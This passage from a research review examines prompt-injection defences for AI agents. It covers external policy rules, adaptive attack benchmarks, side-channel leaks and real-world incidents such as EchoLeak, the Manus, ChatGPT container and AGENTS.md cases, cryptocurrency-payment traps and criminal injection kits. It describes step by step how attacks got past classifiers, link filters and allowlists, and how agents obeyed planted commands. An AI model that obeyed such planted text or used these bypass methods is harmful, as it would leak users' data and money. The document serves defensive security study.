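Training has made injected commands much less successful, but a model can refuse a command for coming from the wrong source only if it identifies the source correctly. More training on known attacks may not fix mistakes about the source, as the Qwen experiment suggests. It also has a drawback, according to Ye and colleagues. A model that can't distinguish fake reasoning from its own can resist the fake only by discounting both, and a model that comes to treat every request to upload a file as suspect will refuse some of its user's real requests.

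An external rule can identify who wrote a message from the software's own records, which the message's style doesn't affect, but it has to read those records directly and not rely on the model's account of them. If a coding agent says that a maintainer recommended a command, ordinary code can search the comments for that command and read the author's name from the data that GitHub returned. If a stranger had forged an author line inside a comment, the code would still find the stranger's name, because it treats the forged line as part of the comment's text.

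The developer also has to label each field of an email separately in these records, as FIDES allows. A single "untrusted" label on the whole email treats the sender's address, which the mail server supplied, the same as the body, which the stranger wrote. A rule that trusts the whole email lets the forgery through, and one that distrusts all of it stops the assistant from acting on the real director's requests.

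## Whether external rules hold under attack, and what they cost

In published tests, external rules that check where a command or value came from have let very few attacks through. Filters and trained models scored similarly until Nasr and colleagues let attackers adapt to them. Narisetty and colleagues warned in June 2026 that the field could be repeating its mistake, because most tests of external rules had also used fixed attacks.

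External rules may hold up better than filters. An attacker only has to find wording that a filter misclassifies, but to beat a rule checked by ordinary code, they must reach the goal with calls the rule allows or mislead a model that supports the rule, such as the one that writes Progent's policies.

### Adaptive tests

Narisetty and colleagues, whose company LaunchSafe builds tools of this kind, tested Progent, which permits only the tool calls on a list. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, which also wrote the policies. They combined eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo workplaces with every attacker goal and ran the test three times. As well as AgentDojo's standard attack, they tried one that presented the attacker's action as a necessary, already approved step, hoping to get the policy-writing model to add the action to the list.

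| Workplace | Attack success, no defence | Standard attack on Progent | Adaptive attack on Progent | User tasks completed under attack, no defence | The same, with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office suite | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

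The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its softer wording made the agent less likely to obey, so the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. They used only one template, and the 4.2% and 2.6% figures represent only about 17 and 13 successful attacks across all three runs.

The weak agent also limits the conclusion. In the office suite, it read the planted commands but only answered the user's question, so attacks failed even without Progent. A stronger agent could carry out more complicated attacks, including ones that reach the attacker's goal through permitted tools.

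Shi and colleagues, who built Progent, had already attacked its policy-writing model, using GPT-4o and software that approved every request for more permissions. According to Narisetty and colleagues, success rates ranged from roughly 0.5% to 4.2%.

A broader test comes from Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*. Their attacker is a language model that revises a planted text over six rounds. It learns only how often each version worked and isn't told which defence it faces. These are the results on three AgentDojo workplaces for two of the five agents, with attack rates as shares of security cases:

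| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: tasks completed without an attack | Fixed attack | Revised attack | GPT-5.4-mini: tasks completed without an attack | Fixed attack | Revised attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% | 77.2% | 6.9% | 8.7% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% | 47.4% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% | 73.7% | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 50.9% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
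| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 52.6% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% | 66.7% | 0.5% | 1.8% |

Revising the attacks got many of them past PIGuard but gained little against Progent, CaMeL or ROPE, which blocks a tool call if a sensitive value in it came from untrusted content. The attack success rate against DRIFT more than doubled on both agents. DRIFT uses a language model to judge whether a text conflicts with the user's task, so an attacker can try to word the text to influence that judgment.

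This is better evidence for external rules than the LaunchSafe test, but six rounds is a short search, and each configuration ran only once. For Progent and DRIFT, the attacker practised against a cheaper helper model than the one in the final test, so the final rates may be too low. Ma and three of the co-authors built ROPE.

Results outside AgentDojo are less favourable. *APEX* applied the AutoDojo method to part of ASB, a benchmark that places tools made for the attack among the agent's legitimate ones. The attack success rate against CaMeL rose from 10.75% to 26.25%, while the rate against an undefended agent rose from 41.00% to 86.25%. The rate against the paper's own system stayed at zero. CaMeL needs policies written for each setting, so the quality of those policies may partly explain why it did worse on ASB than on AgentDojo.

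*INFUSE* (2026) tests Progent and a simplified version of CaMeL as gates on shell commands (text commands to the operating system). Neither measurably improved security across five models, although the researchers limit this finding to their own adaptations. None of these tests included FIDES.

A rule can be very strong when the harm is easy to define. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an attacker spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets from a model under nine defensive set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was ordinary code that checked each reply before the user received it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Most of what an email assistant does is harder to define than a list of secrets.

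### Wrong labels at the start

CaMeL, FIDES and ROPE depend on knowing where each piece of data came from. If software labels a stranger's text as trusted when it arrives, every later check can work correctly and still let the attack through. Narisetty and colleagues found that none of the systems they surveyed fully specified how to assign these labels, so someone still has to decide which headers, stretches of text or other agents to trust.

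Li and colleagues point out that one AgentDojo attack appears in the main text of a website owned by Dora, a harmless character, so a defence can't easily tell whether Dora or an attacker wrote the instruction. In their own benchmark, AgentDyn, they put such attacks in an advertising banner, because outsiders can buy that space. A single label for the whole page would then be wrong for either Dora's text or the advert.

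Narisetty and colleagues suggest adding provenance, a record of where data came from, to tools like Progent, which developers can attach to an existing agent. This is difficult because such software can monitor only the agent's tool calls and their results. If the model reads an account number in a stranger's email and later puts it in a payment, the software can't monitor the reasoning that connected the two. It could search for matching text, but it might miss a reworded message.

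### Wrong policies

A rule can be too strict and too loose at the same time. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal led by NVIDIA researchers, shows this with CaMeL's rule for payments in AgentDojo. Roughly, the rule allows a payment only if the user specified the recipient and the recipient is permitted to see all the details of the call.

If the user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the rule blocks this legitimate payment because the account details come from the bill. If the user asks it to pay Joe back for a bouquet from a certain shop, the rule accepts the recipient because the user named Joe. But the agent looks up the price on the web, and an attacker who controls that page can inflate the amount because the rule doesn't check where the amount came from.

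A language model can write a narrower policy for each request, but it can make mistakes or be deceived. Xiang and colleagues criticise Progent for giving its policy-writing model raw tool results, which may contain an attacker's text, so its protection depends on careful approval. Li and colleagues found that Progent's policies became less accurate with a large set of tools, and that over a long task the mistakes accumulated until the policies blocked almost every useful tool.

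### Leaks through the choice of action

An agent can reveal private data without putting any of it in a message. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the researchers who built CaMeL demonstrated two such leaks against their own system. In the first type, the program's next step depends on a private value. For example:

```
salary = get_salary("colleague")
if salary > 50000:
    open_page(page_a)
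else:
    open_page(page_b)
```

Suppose an agent opens one of two web pages depending on whether a colleague earns more than 50,000. Neither address contains the salary, so a check on the arguments of the agent's tool call finds nothing wrong. But whoever runs the pages can see which one the agent opened, and so learn whether the colleague earns more than that.

If an observer can distinguish N different courses of action, one run can reveal up to log₂ N bits. Here N is 2, so the leak is at most one bit. A program that opened a page once for every thousand in the salary, up to 200 times, would have 201 possible outcomes. It could leak up to log₂ 201, or about 7.7 bits, which is enough to reveal the salary to within a thousand.

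The second type uses errors. The attacker's text makes the program fail only if some private condition is true, so an observer can tell whether it is true by whether the next visible step happens. The CaMeL paper also discusses a leak through timing, which CaMeL's implementation reduces.

To close the first leak, the check could treat everything inside the "if" and "else" branches as though it contained the salary. That would block both pages, but also many harmless programs. It would also make the checking software more complicated and harder to verify. Stealing a staff file through these leaks would be slow, but a single bit is enough to reveal whether a company plans to dismiss someone.

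### Harm through permitted actions

An attacker may not need a forbidden action at all. Wang and colleagues tested this with AgentPI, a benchmark in which the agent's next step depends on what it finds. Progent and MELON stopped nearly all attacks that made the agent call a different tool or exceed instructions the user had told it to follow. They did little against three other types:

- changing a value, such as an account number, in a call the user wanted
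- planting a false fact, such as a fake weather report, so that the agent takes the wrong branch of an "if" instruction
- distorting a calculation, for instance so that the agent picks the highest price and not the lowest

In each case the tool is permitted and the call looks normal. A rule that also tracks where data comes from could stop some of these attacks, for example by requiring the account number to come from the user's contacts. It can't stop the weather attack, because the forecast has to come from an outside source. Narisetty and colleagues say they next want to test an attack confined to permitted actions.

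### Adding meetings to a calendar

Suppose the employee tells the email assistant to "add any meeting requests in my email to my calendar". Only the emails contain the meetings, so text from outsiders has to determine both whether the assistant adds an entry and what the entry says. The designs would handle a stranger's meeting request differently:

| Design | What would happen |
|---|---|
| Biba's rule | Reading the email lowers the assistant's trust level, so the check blocks the calendar entry |
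| Dual-model pattern | The quarantined model answers yes or no and extracts the details, which the controller passes to the calendar |
| CaMeL | A program written in advance has the quarantined model examine each email. If the calendar rule requires trusted attendees, the system has to ask the employee |
| FIDES | The planning model learns only whether there is a request. The details go straight to the calendar if the policy accepts untrusted ones |
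| Progent | The first policy allows reading mail and adding entries, so the meeting goes in. Replying to the sender would need a new permission |

None of these designs can distinguish a new client's genuine request from a fake one. They differ in whether they let both through, block both or ask. The rules can still stop the fake request from leading to something worse, such as an email containing staff records. A false calendar entry is a nuisance, but the employee can delete it. If the request were to pay any invoices in the inbox, the same weakness would cost money.

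Asking the employee gives the attacker a person to deceive and adds to approval fatigue. Narisetty and colleagues consider tasks of this kind the deepest open problem in the field, because nobody has a principled account of which ones a developer can secure. *APEX* acknowledges a similar limit, that a contract fixed in advance can't fully express a request to carry out the to-do items in an email. It suggests stating who may supply instructions and which actions those instructions may authorise, and asking the user before changing either.

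### Good scores from ignoring context

Results on AgentDojo miss much of this loss in task completion, because few of its tasks require a change of plan. The tasks in AgentDyn take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's, and give the agent about 33 tools to choose from. For example, a website may email the agent a login code halfway through a purchase, and the agent then has to open a mailbox that the user's request didn't mention. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent completed 51.7% of tasks with no defence, 36.7% with DRIFT, 25.0% with Progent and none with CaMeL. CaMeL also scored zero with the three other models in the main comparison.

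When Ma and colleagues ran Progent on AgentDyn with two other agents, the agents completed less than 7% of tasks, although on AgentDojo Progent had lowered no agent's completion rate by more than about 11 percentage points. With ROPE, GPT-4o-mini completed 43.3% of AgentDyn tasks, compared with 46.7% with no defence, and revised attacks succeeded only 2.9% of the time. ROPE checks where sensitive values come from but doesn't fix a plan or a list of tools, so much of the over-blocking may come from deciding too early what the agent will need, rather than from external rules as such. However, ROPE's developers produced that result themselves, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash the drop in completion was larger, from 36.7% to 25.0%.

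In February 2026, Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the whole field. They judged that 34 of 41 published defences couldn't handle tasks in which the user authorises the agent to act on what it finds, such as following a project's configuration file. On benchmarks without such tasks, a defence can suppress outside text and still score well. They class Progent among the seven defences that can handle these tasks, yet with GPT-4o-mini it completed fewer than 30% of AgentPI's tasks even without an attack. It took 79% as long as the undefended agent because it often refused early, so a low running time can be a sign of over-blocking.

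When the agent does keep working, the rules can require much more computation. In the LaunchSafe test, Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, and CaMeL's developers reported that it used almost three times as many tokens as an ordinary agent.

Some developers may reasonably prefer a weaker defence that lets the agent complete more tasks. In a test by Chang and colleagues on newly written cases, CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 17.5% to 2.5% but completed only 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, a filter that uses a language model to find and remove injected text, let 7.5% of attacks succeed and completed 90% of the tasks. Those attacks didn't adapt to the defence, though, and adapting has helped attackers much more against filters than against rules.

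### A middle course

Xiang and colleagues want to keep external rules but let them change during a task. In their example, an agent has to chart last week's sales, and the billing service replies that the web address in the agent's plan no longer works. If the plan is fixed, the agent can only repeat the failed request. A useful agent would look up the new address, but to do that it has to read outside text, which an attacker could have written.

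Their design divides the work between four components:

1. An orchestrator writes a plan, which describes how to do the task, and a policy, which describes what the agent may do.
2. An approver reviews the plan and policy, along with any later changes.
3. An executor proposes each action.
4. An enforcer checks the action against the current policy before it runs.

The approver may be a language model, because ordinary code can't judge whether a new web address serves the user's purpose. It receives a structured record of the proposed change, with details such as the old address, the new one and the step affected, but doesn't read web pages or emails. It decides only whether the change fits the task.

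They also propose having the agent state which instructions it intends to follow, so that software can search the prompt to find where each one came from. If an instruction came from outside, the system can block it or ask the user. The system can also check whether the agent predicted, before reading the source, that it would contain instructions. An installation guide should contain them, for example, so the system might pass them on for review, but it would reject any instructions found in a source where the agent predicted none.

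Another proposal is to have a model write a small checking program for a single step. If the user wants a company's fourth-quarter revenue, the program could accept only a number from the right cell of a table and ignore the prose on the page.

In the calendar task, the restructuring email might still persuade the agent to ask for the staff records. The approver would then see a request to add staff lookup and outgoing mail to a calendar task, but not the email that prompted it. The request is much easier to judge than the email. A fake meeting request would still get through, because the employee asked the agent to add meetings.

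Xiang and colleagues accept that some decisions need a person, however good the model is. Only the user knows which emails count as "urgent". A bug report may tell a coding agent to download and run a program to reproduce the fault, and human programmers also make the mistake of following such advice. The researchers suggest asking the user for clarification and consent at the start, so that the agent interrupts less later.

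The proposal aims to make easy attacks fail and successful ones require substantial resources, but it does not guarantee complete protection. Companies expect roughly the same of human assistants, who sometimes fall for phishing. The proposal includes no experiments, and two of its assumptions may not hold. A structured record can still contain values the attacker chose, and an approver given only a web address may be unable to tell who owns it. Tracing instructions works only if the agent reports every instruction it intends to follow, and Xiang and colleagues hypothesise that models can be trained to do this.

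DRIFT offers some indirect evidence, because it also starts with a plan and uses a model to approve changes. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 18.3% of tasks with DRIFT and 46.7% without a defence, and revising the attacks raised their success rate against DRIFT from 3.6% to 7.7%. Xiang and colleagues think an attacker can still steer DRIFT's approving model through the agent's earlier actions. Their own approver would also judge changes prompted by what the agent had read, so it would need testing against the same kind of attack.

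## Whether test results predict what happens to deployed agents

In a test, researchers choose an agent, give it something worth stealing and attack it until they succeed or run out of attempts. Real attackers pick their own targets, and many may not try very hard. Some security researchers therefore think most real attacks are crude and fail. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* suggests that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well.

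Others think tests understate the danger, because a determined attacker could exploit weaknesses that benchmarks leave out, and the product attacked may be able to read a company's mail and files. Even developers with strong defences don't claim those defences are complete. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that prompt injection isn't the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on".

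### Commands planted on the public web

Google and the security company Forcepoint both searched the web for planted commands and published their results in the same week of April 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

In *AI threats in the wild*, Google describes searching Common Crawl, a public archive that captures two to three billion web pages each month, for prompt injections. Software first looked for phrases common in such attacks, but most matches were false alarms, such as articles explaining prompt injection. Google then used Gemini to check whether each passage seemed out of place on its page, and people reviewed the results.

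The real injections were mostly pranks, advice on how to summarise the page, advertising, and attempts to keep AI agents away. A few were meant to steal data or delete files, but these looked like experiments by individual website owners. Google found no significant use of the advanced data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

Google reported that the number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no counts, so the rise could be from 25 to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. It also doesn't say whether it adjusted for differences in snapshot size.

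Forcepoint's researchers searched live sites for four similar phrases. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten of the results. One page contained instructions for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, and another contained instructions to delete what looked like a backup folder. A third contained a request for a secret key but also included the word "flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking exercise, so it may have been a puzzle. Other pages contained instructions to write a poem about corn or credit the page's author.

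Sewani writes that every case ends with the agent carrying out a real action, but presents only the text on the pages as evidence and identifies no agent that obeyed it. The PayPal page shows that somebody wrote payment instructions for an agent. Forcepoint would need something like a payment record or an agent's log to show that the attack worked.

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, provide the missing counts. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl and found injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million. With two further sources, they collected 15,387 injections, some of which had more than one purpose:

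| Purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal information or copyright | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Sewani took identical wording across sites as a sign of organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of all injections, but they found no evidence of coordination. The most common template is just a request for random numbers, so people may be copying one another.

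Thirteen models also had to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections. Closed commercial models obeyed in five of 800 runs (0.6%), and small open models in 50 of 1,200 (4.2%). Some injections failed because long pages overflowed a model's memory and left it unable to answer, rather than because the model resisted. The models also had no tools, so the test couldn't show whether an agent would have acted on the commands.

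This is good evidence that crude injections are common and mostly fail, but much weaker evidence that most attacks are crude, because all three searches began with well-known phrases. The restructuring email contains no order to ignore earlier instructions, so such a search would probably miss it. The searches also covered public pages but not inboxes, where an attacker can write to a chosen victim.

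### A real trap and a test of the same trap

One case from July 2026 allows a more direct comparison. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to make agents pay in cryptocurrency. One site posed as the download page for a programming library and contained instructions for agents to buy a licence.

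Zscaler then built an agent with a browser and a payment tool, and tried the trap on 26 models. Four paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, the attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the site requested. The trap could work on some models, but there is no sign that it caught a deployed agent, perhaps because few agents with a cryptocurrency wallet visited the page.

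Zscaler suspects that the attacker kept the price between $1 and $5 to stay within agents' spending limits. A spending limit would still reduce each victim's loss, but it wouldn't stop the attacker from collecting small sums from many victims.

### EchoLeak

The best-documented attack on a shipped product is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which worked against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's mail and documents. The security company Aim Security reported it to Microsoft in January 2025.

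In the EchoLeak attack, the attacker only had to send an email, and the victim didn't have to open it. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that the attack began when the victim asked Copilot about a subject the email mentioned, such as staff onboarding, and Copilot retrieved the email while looking for an answer.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack got past several gates in turn:

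1. A classifier for detecting injections missed the command because the email seemed to address its human reader.
2. The model obeyed, and put private data into a web address in its answer.
3. A filter that removed outside links from answers didn't recognise the format of this one.
4. The chat window loaded images automatically, but only from approved sites. One of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, so it passed the data to the attacker.

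The link filter and the list of approved sites were both rules in ordinary code. The list failed because an approved site forwarded the request. OpenAI avoids this weakness by checking exact addresses. Multiplying the failure rates of the four defences to estimate the attack's chance of success would not have made sense, because the researchers designed the attack to pass each one.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public learned of it. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now removes embedded images and this type of link from outside content. In a statement that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Microsoft said Aim's report had allowed it to address the problem before it affected customers.

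Nobody has shown that EchoLeak harmed a user. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. Both scores rate what an attacker could do with the flaw, whether or not anyone has done it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, but Willison (2025) considered it an extended version of attacks that had already appeared in a dozen products. If Willison is right, developers had plenty of warning about such attacks and still left a way for data to get out.

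### Other attacks on shipped products

Researchers at Salt Labs attacked Manus, an agent that can connect to Gmail. Manus recognised their first hidden command and warned the user. They then sent a command in an unusual encoding, which Manus decoded by running it as code on its server. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that Manus still warned the user, but only after the code had run. The code was harmless, and Manus has since fixed the flaw.

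A demonstrated attack on ChatGPT exploited a failure in containment. ChatGPT runs code in containers, isolated environments meant to keep each user's data separate. Check Point Research found that containers belonging to different accounts could leave messages for one another in an internal service for installing software. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes how a prompt or shared conversation could make the victim's agent check that service for commands. The agent then collected the victim's Gmail data and left it there for the attacker. OpenAI closed this route.

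The case closest to a real attack involves AGENTS.md, a file that coding agents read for instructions about a project. Forever Security says it found a malicious one in the Downloads folder on a customer's computer. The file contained instructions for agents to install malware and steal login tokens, and the company stopped the attack before it did serious damage. It couldn't establish how the file got there, but suspects a website downloaded it without the user's permission.

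Codex and Claude Code both followed the file when the researchers repeated the attack. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the researchers don't consider this a bug that the developers can patch, because the agents are supposed to follow such files. The trust boundary was in the wrong place, since the agents treated any file with the right name as authoritative. The researchers advise users not to start agents in the Downloads folder and to keep sandboxes and approval prompts on.

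### Criminal tools for sale

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reports that criminals are starting to sell tools for these attacks. Proofpoint found the tools advertised on closed forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The tools produce emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages that contain hidden commands. An invitation can enter the victim's calendar automatically, so an agent may read it before the victim does.

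Proofpoint calls the tools experimental and doubts whether an agent would even process the command in one of the PDFs. Advertising the tools is evidence that a seller expects customers, but not that the tools work. Still, they would let people without much technical skill send injections that look like ordinary business mail, and searches of public web pages wouldn't find these emails.

### The ChatGPT email

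The restructuring email that outside researchers tried on ChatGPT in 2025 worked in half of the tests, but the user's request in those tests favoured the attacker. The user told ChatGPT to research the day's mail and check every source that might have information about the new employee process, and the email claimed to offer such a source. OpenAI doesn't say how many times the testers ran the attack, or how often it would have worked if the user had only asked for a summary.

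OpenAI also says that most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses. Both statements can be true. If 99 crude emails always fail and one clever email works half the time, nearly all the attacks fail, but an attacker who has the clever one needs two attempts on average to succeed.

The attacks OpenAI knows about may not be typical either. A refusal is easy to find in a log, while a successful theft may look like normal work, so attacks could seem to succeed less often than they do. But researchers are more likely to report an attack that worked. Without counts, nobody outside OpenAI can tell which effect is larger.

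OpenAI has noticed that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation fraudsters use on people. Khodayari and colleagues, however, found that 99% of injections on the web simply tried to replace the model's task. Their phrase search explains part of the difference, and website owners who want to annoy a crawler also have less reason to write a convincing email than someone trying to steal data does.

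### Why the two kinds of evidence differ

A test measures how often an attack works once an agent has read it. The number of reported incidents depends on three other things as well:

reported incidents = N × a × p × r

The expected number of reported attacks is N × a × p × r, where N is the number of times agents read a planted command, a is the share of those cases in which the agent has the permissions the attack needs, p is the chance that such an agent obeys and nothing else stops it, and r is the share of successful attacks that somebody notices and reports. As an invented example, if N is 100,000, a is 1%, p is 5% and r is 10%, the expected number of reports is five. If N is only 1,000, the expected number is 0.05, so there would usually be no reports even though the agents are just as easy to fool. A lack of reported victims is therefore weak evidence about p.

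The scenarios researchers choose can make p look too high. Gray Swan built its benchmark from attacks that had already worked, so it is harder than the ordinary web. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* tested an email summariser with no safeguards, whereas the EchoLeak attack had to get past several. Tests can also make p look too low, because a benchmark for models doesn't include the Teams service that forwarded Copilot's data or the internal service that ChatGPT's containers shared. Even Opus 5's very low rates therefore don't rule out failures involving such services in a product built on it.

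How often attackers try depends on their motivation, which can change much faster than the models do. Proofpoint expects more criminals to target agents as more companies use them, and Google expects automation to make the attacks cheaper. A product could then have many more incidents even if its test results stayed the same.

Agents' permissions vary widely between users as well as between products. TechRadar's article on Manus cites a Menlo survey in which 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email, but only 20% to financial accounts. A planted payment request that is harmless when an agent can only summarise pages can cost the user money when the agent is able to spend it.

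Many successful attacks could also go unreported. The EchoLeak email told Copilot not to mention it, so the victim would have noticed at most a broken image. ShadowLeak was a demonstration attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, using a flaw that OpenAI fixed in August 2025. It sent the stolen data out from OpenAI's servers, so the theft might not have appeared in the logs of the victim's company. One of the criminal tools creates calendar invitations that tell the agent to delete the command afterwards.

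*Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page with hidden text meant to make an AI system approve its advertisement. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success against a working ad reviewer. It rates such attacks by what the attacker wanted because defenders have little information about which ones succeed. Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak is better evidence than a lack of complaints because Microsoft can search its own servers' records, but it depends on how thorough the search was.

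### What developers would have to publish

Developers hold most of the data needed to settle the dispute. For each product, they would have to publish:

- the number of sessions in which an agent read outside text, broken down by the agent's permissions
- the number of planted commands they detected, which gate stopped each one, and how many the agent carried out
- the number of attempts each attacker made, and how many legitimate actions the gates blocked
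- the harm from each confirmed incident, and how the developer learned of it

These figures would leave out attacks that no gate detected. Reviewers could estimate how common those are by examining a random sample of complete sessions, with the users' consent. If they found no successful attack in 30,000 sessions, they could say with 95% confidence that the true rate was below about one in 10,000. In a product with ten million daily sessions, that would still allow up to about 1,000 successful attacks a day. Reviewers would learn more by concentrating on sessions in which the agent read outside text and then sent data or money.

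Developers could also collect real attacks and replay them in a copy of the product, switching off one gate at a time to measure how much each contributes. If the models that do best on benchmarks also resisted these attacks best, a company would have good reason to rely on benchmarks when choosing a model. The company would still need figures from products with similar permissions to estimate how many incidents to expect.
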